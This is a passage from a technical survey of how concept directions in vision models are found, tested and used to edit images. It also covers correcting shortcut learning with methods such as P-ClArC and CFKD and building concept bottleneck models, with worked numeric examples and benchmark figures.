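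The researchers first generated 1,280 directions in the GAN's input space, choosing ones that made limited changes to a picture. Online workers described the difference between pictures before and after a move along each direction. After cleaning, their 5,120 descriptions contained 1,372 terms that appeared more than once. The researchers then used regression to find a direction for each term, assuming that the direction for "tall red building" is roughly the sum of those for "tall", "red" and "building".

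In a test of the result, other people saw a picture and four altered versions, and picked the version that matched a given term. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. They were right 66% of the time on new pictures of the same kind of scene, and 39% when the direction came from a different kind of scene. The paper describes the latter result as a majority, but its table gives 39%. Accuracy was 44% for combinations of two terms, which were harder because two of the wrong versions each contained one of the right concepts.

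Among the most common terms, people recognised attributes such as colours 79% of the time, objects 64% of the time, and changes in size, position or perspective 47% of the time. This comes closer than anything in the previous section to testing whether people can bring a concept about, because a word from one group produced a change that others often recognised. However, software made the change, and it did so in a generator's space.

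### Changing a model's output

An intervention on a classifier can change the embedding directly, without editing the image. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) uses this to explain individual mistakes by looking for changes in concepts that would correct them. Suppose an image of a zebra with faint stripes has the embedding (3, −0.2). With the earlier readout, its zebra score is 2.9 and its horse score is 3.1, so the classifier labels it a horse. Adding half a unit along the stripes direction gives (3, 0.3), with a zebra score of 3.15 and a horse score of 2.85. The classifier now labels it a zebra, so the explanation for the mistake is that the stripes were too faint.

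In models trained on data with misleading correlations, the method could identify the correlation from one misclassified picture. But it can attribute errors only to concepts for which someone has supplied a direction.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a method that needs no labels or chosen concept. An SAE breaks an embedding into its active features, and the method multiplies their values by a factor above 1. It then adds a multiple of the resulting change in their sum to the embedding. If the active features add up to (2, 1) and the factor is 1.5, the change is (1, 0.5). The method scales every active feature by the same factor, so it strengthens the features of a misleading background along with those of the object.

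### When two directions overlap

Many edits also change features they weren't meant to change. Suppose the direction for "beard" is (1, 0) and the direction for "male" is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. Moving one unit along "beard" then raises the value along "male" by 0.6, so adding a beard to a woman's face could make the rest of the face look more masculine.

One remedy is to subtract the part of the "beard" direction that lies along "male". Removing 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from (1, 0) leaves (0.64, −0.48). Adding this vector doesn't change the value along "male", but it raises the value along "beard" by only 0.64 instead of 1.

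An overlap is not always an error. The calculation above uses (0.6, 0.8) both to write and to read "male", but if the two vectors are the true writing directions, the correct reading direction for "male" is (0, 1.25), and a step along "beard" doesn't change that reading. The edit is wrong if the vector for "beard" includes some of "male", for example because most of the bearded faces used to fit it were men's.

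*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* examines this problem in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled for 40 attributes. Attributes that often occur together, such as smiling and a slightly open mouth, had similar directions. The researchers added a training penalty that pushes the directions towards right angles with each other. After 300 rounds of training, the directions were almost perpendicular, and on average they detected their attributes nearly as well as before. Detection improved for some attributes and got worse for others, with the largest drop for "young".

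They then used the directions to edit faces in a diffusion autoencoder, a generator that can reconstruct a picture from an embedding. In their examples, moving along the original direction for "necktie" also added a moustache and glasses, while the adjusted direction mainly added the tie.

Forcing every pair of concept directions to be perpendicular assumes that the network stores the concepts that way, which it may not. Good detection doesn't justify the assumption, because Ramaswamy and colleagues found that very different directions can detect the same concept. Testing the effects of using a direction is more informative. The benchmark *SwordBench* (2026) checks whether steering with concept vectors or SAEs disturbs unrelated concepts.

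### Removing a shortcut from a classifier

A classifier can score well by relying on a spurious cue, such as a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of horses. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended signals. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced a method called P-ClArC, which fits a direction for the cue and removes it from every embedding. If *v* is the direction at length 1 and *z* is the average embedding of pictures without the cue, the corrected embedding is

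*h* − (*v* · *h*)*v* + (*v* · *z*)*v*

Suppose *v* is (1, 0), *z* is (0.5, 2) and a picture with a watermark has the embedding (4, 1). The corrected embedding is (0.5, 1). The value along the watermark direction is now typical of a clean picture, and the rest of the embedding is unchanged.

The same paper notes that the method depends entirely on how well the direction describes the cue. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* tests this with two cues that often appear together. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise blond hair after adding a timestamp to 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to 50% of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of those without. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction helped only slightly on pictures with timestamps and clearly lowered accuracy on clean ones. Removing the adjusted direction worked well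 on both. This is the best evidence for the adjustment, though the researchers had created the overlap between timestamps and boxes themselves.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares several corrections under harder conditions. Most of its training sets had only 800 pictures. In the versions shown below, apart from the follicles, the cue matched the class in 98% of pictures, which left eight exceptions in each class to learn from. The corrections included:

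- **P-ClArC**, followed by some retraining.
- **RR-ClArC**, which retrains the classifier with a penalty for responding to the cue's direction.
- **DFR**, which uses no concept direction and refits the readout on a small balanced set.
- **CFKD**, which generates altered pictures, has an expert check their labels, and adds the useful ones to the training set.

The table gives accuracy averaged over four equally weighted groups, made up of each class with and without the cue.

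| Task and misleading cue | Before | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 52.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; watermark | 51.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 57.5% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 73.1% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour tint | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 63.2% | 78.7% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

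The average over all nine versions of the datasets rises from 64.7% to 75.2% with P-ClArC, 78.9% with RR-ClArC and 84.1% with CFKD. Using directions to correct the classifier therefore helps but doesn't remove the problem. After P-ClArC, the classifier recognised only 27.6% of the pictures in the worst group of the smiling task, up from 7.3%. The gain was smallest when the cue was gender, which depends on many details of a face and may not have one clean direction. The uncorrected classifier also relied less on that cue, so there was less room to improve.

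The comparison favours CFKD in two ways. A classifier trained on balanced data replaced CFKD's human expert, and few real projects have anything as reliable. DFR had to reuse training pictures, although its designers recommend separate ones, and in most cases it had only 32. It did much better on the follicles, where it had 372.

Both direction-based methods require knowing which pictures contain the cue before the correction, and finding this out may be the hardest step in practice. The researchers tried to identify these pictures by clustering heat maps of what the classifier relied on, but the results were too poor to use for four of the nine datasets. The settings were also hard to choose, because most validation sets contained only two pictures from each rare group.

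A direction that accurately represents a shortcut can still be useful elsewhere in the same classifier, yet P-ClArC changes every picture, whatever its class. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) found that filters that responded to a watermark also detected white strokes in written characters. Removing these filters could harm classes that use them legitimately, so the paper suggests a separate correction for each class. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) similarly found that groups of directions linked to a shortcut still carried some legitimate evidence.

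### Whether people find and fix faults

Few controlled studies have tested whether people can use such directions to find or fix real faults. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) tested whether heat maps helped 54 people identify defective classifiers. The participants relied mainly on the classifiers' predictions, even when they had the heat maps. People might make better use of directions, since heat maps don't name a concept, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will use an explanation just because it is available.

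*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a task closer to the question, in which participants examine the concepts that two classifiers use and mark those that seem irrelevant to the prediction. The researchers show one classifier's concepts as image patches and the other's as words, including some words they added as possible false leads. But the participants know there are faults to find and have a list to choose from, and an engineer checking a new classifier may have neither advantage.

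Clinicians assessed the method of Abid and colleagues in two medical applications and confirmed that its insights were useful. This is encouraging, but confirming a fault that a method has already identified is easier than finding one. A proper test would give one group the directions and another group only example pictures and predictions, then compare how many real faults each group fixed.

### Building named concepts into the model

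A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts named concepts and then predicts the class from them, so there is no need to search for directions. A doctor could see that a skin classifier had predicted an irregular pattern, correct that value if it was wrong, and get a new diagnosis.

This requires someone to choose the concepts and usually label them in the training pictures. CLIP can supply approximate labels instead, but may get them wrong. A named concept can also respond to the wrong thing, such as a hospital's label in the corner of a chest X-ray. Marking the correct location of every concept would help, but it takes more work.

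In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to check this without location labels. Their CBM predicts concepts from StyleGAN codes instead of classifier embeddings, so they can move a picture's code along a concept's direction and see which pixels change. Large steps also alter correlated features, and very small ones may change too little to see, so they try a range of step sizes and keep the regions that change repeatedly. In their examples, these regions were smaller and more specific than those from other methods, but their method requires training a generator and an encoder for each kind of picture.

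The concept predictions were less impressive. The researchers measured them with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported concepts that are correct with the share of concepts actually present that the model finds. The average was 63% for seven concepts in skin pictures and 39% for 14 concepts in chest X-rays, where an ordinary CBM also scored 39%. If both shares were 39%, about six in ten reported findings would be wrong, and the model would miss about the same proportion of real ones. A doctor would have to correct so many values that the named concepts might save little work.

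These tests also avoid the problem of an incomplete list, because the researchers defined the classes by the concepts. They counted a skin picture as melanoma if it showed at least two of the seven concepts. In most real tasks, nobody knows whether the list contains everything that matters, and a strict CBM can't use anything outside it.

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines named concepts with learned directions in an SAE and tests the result on UnCLIP, which generates pictures from CLIP embeddings. In the paper's examples, steering with the combined model produced better pictures than steering with an ordinary SAE, whose results tended to be noisy.
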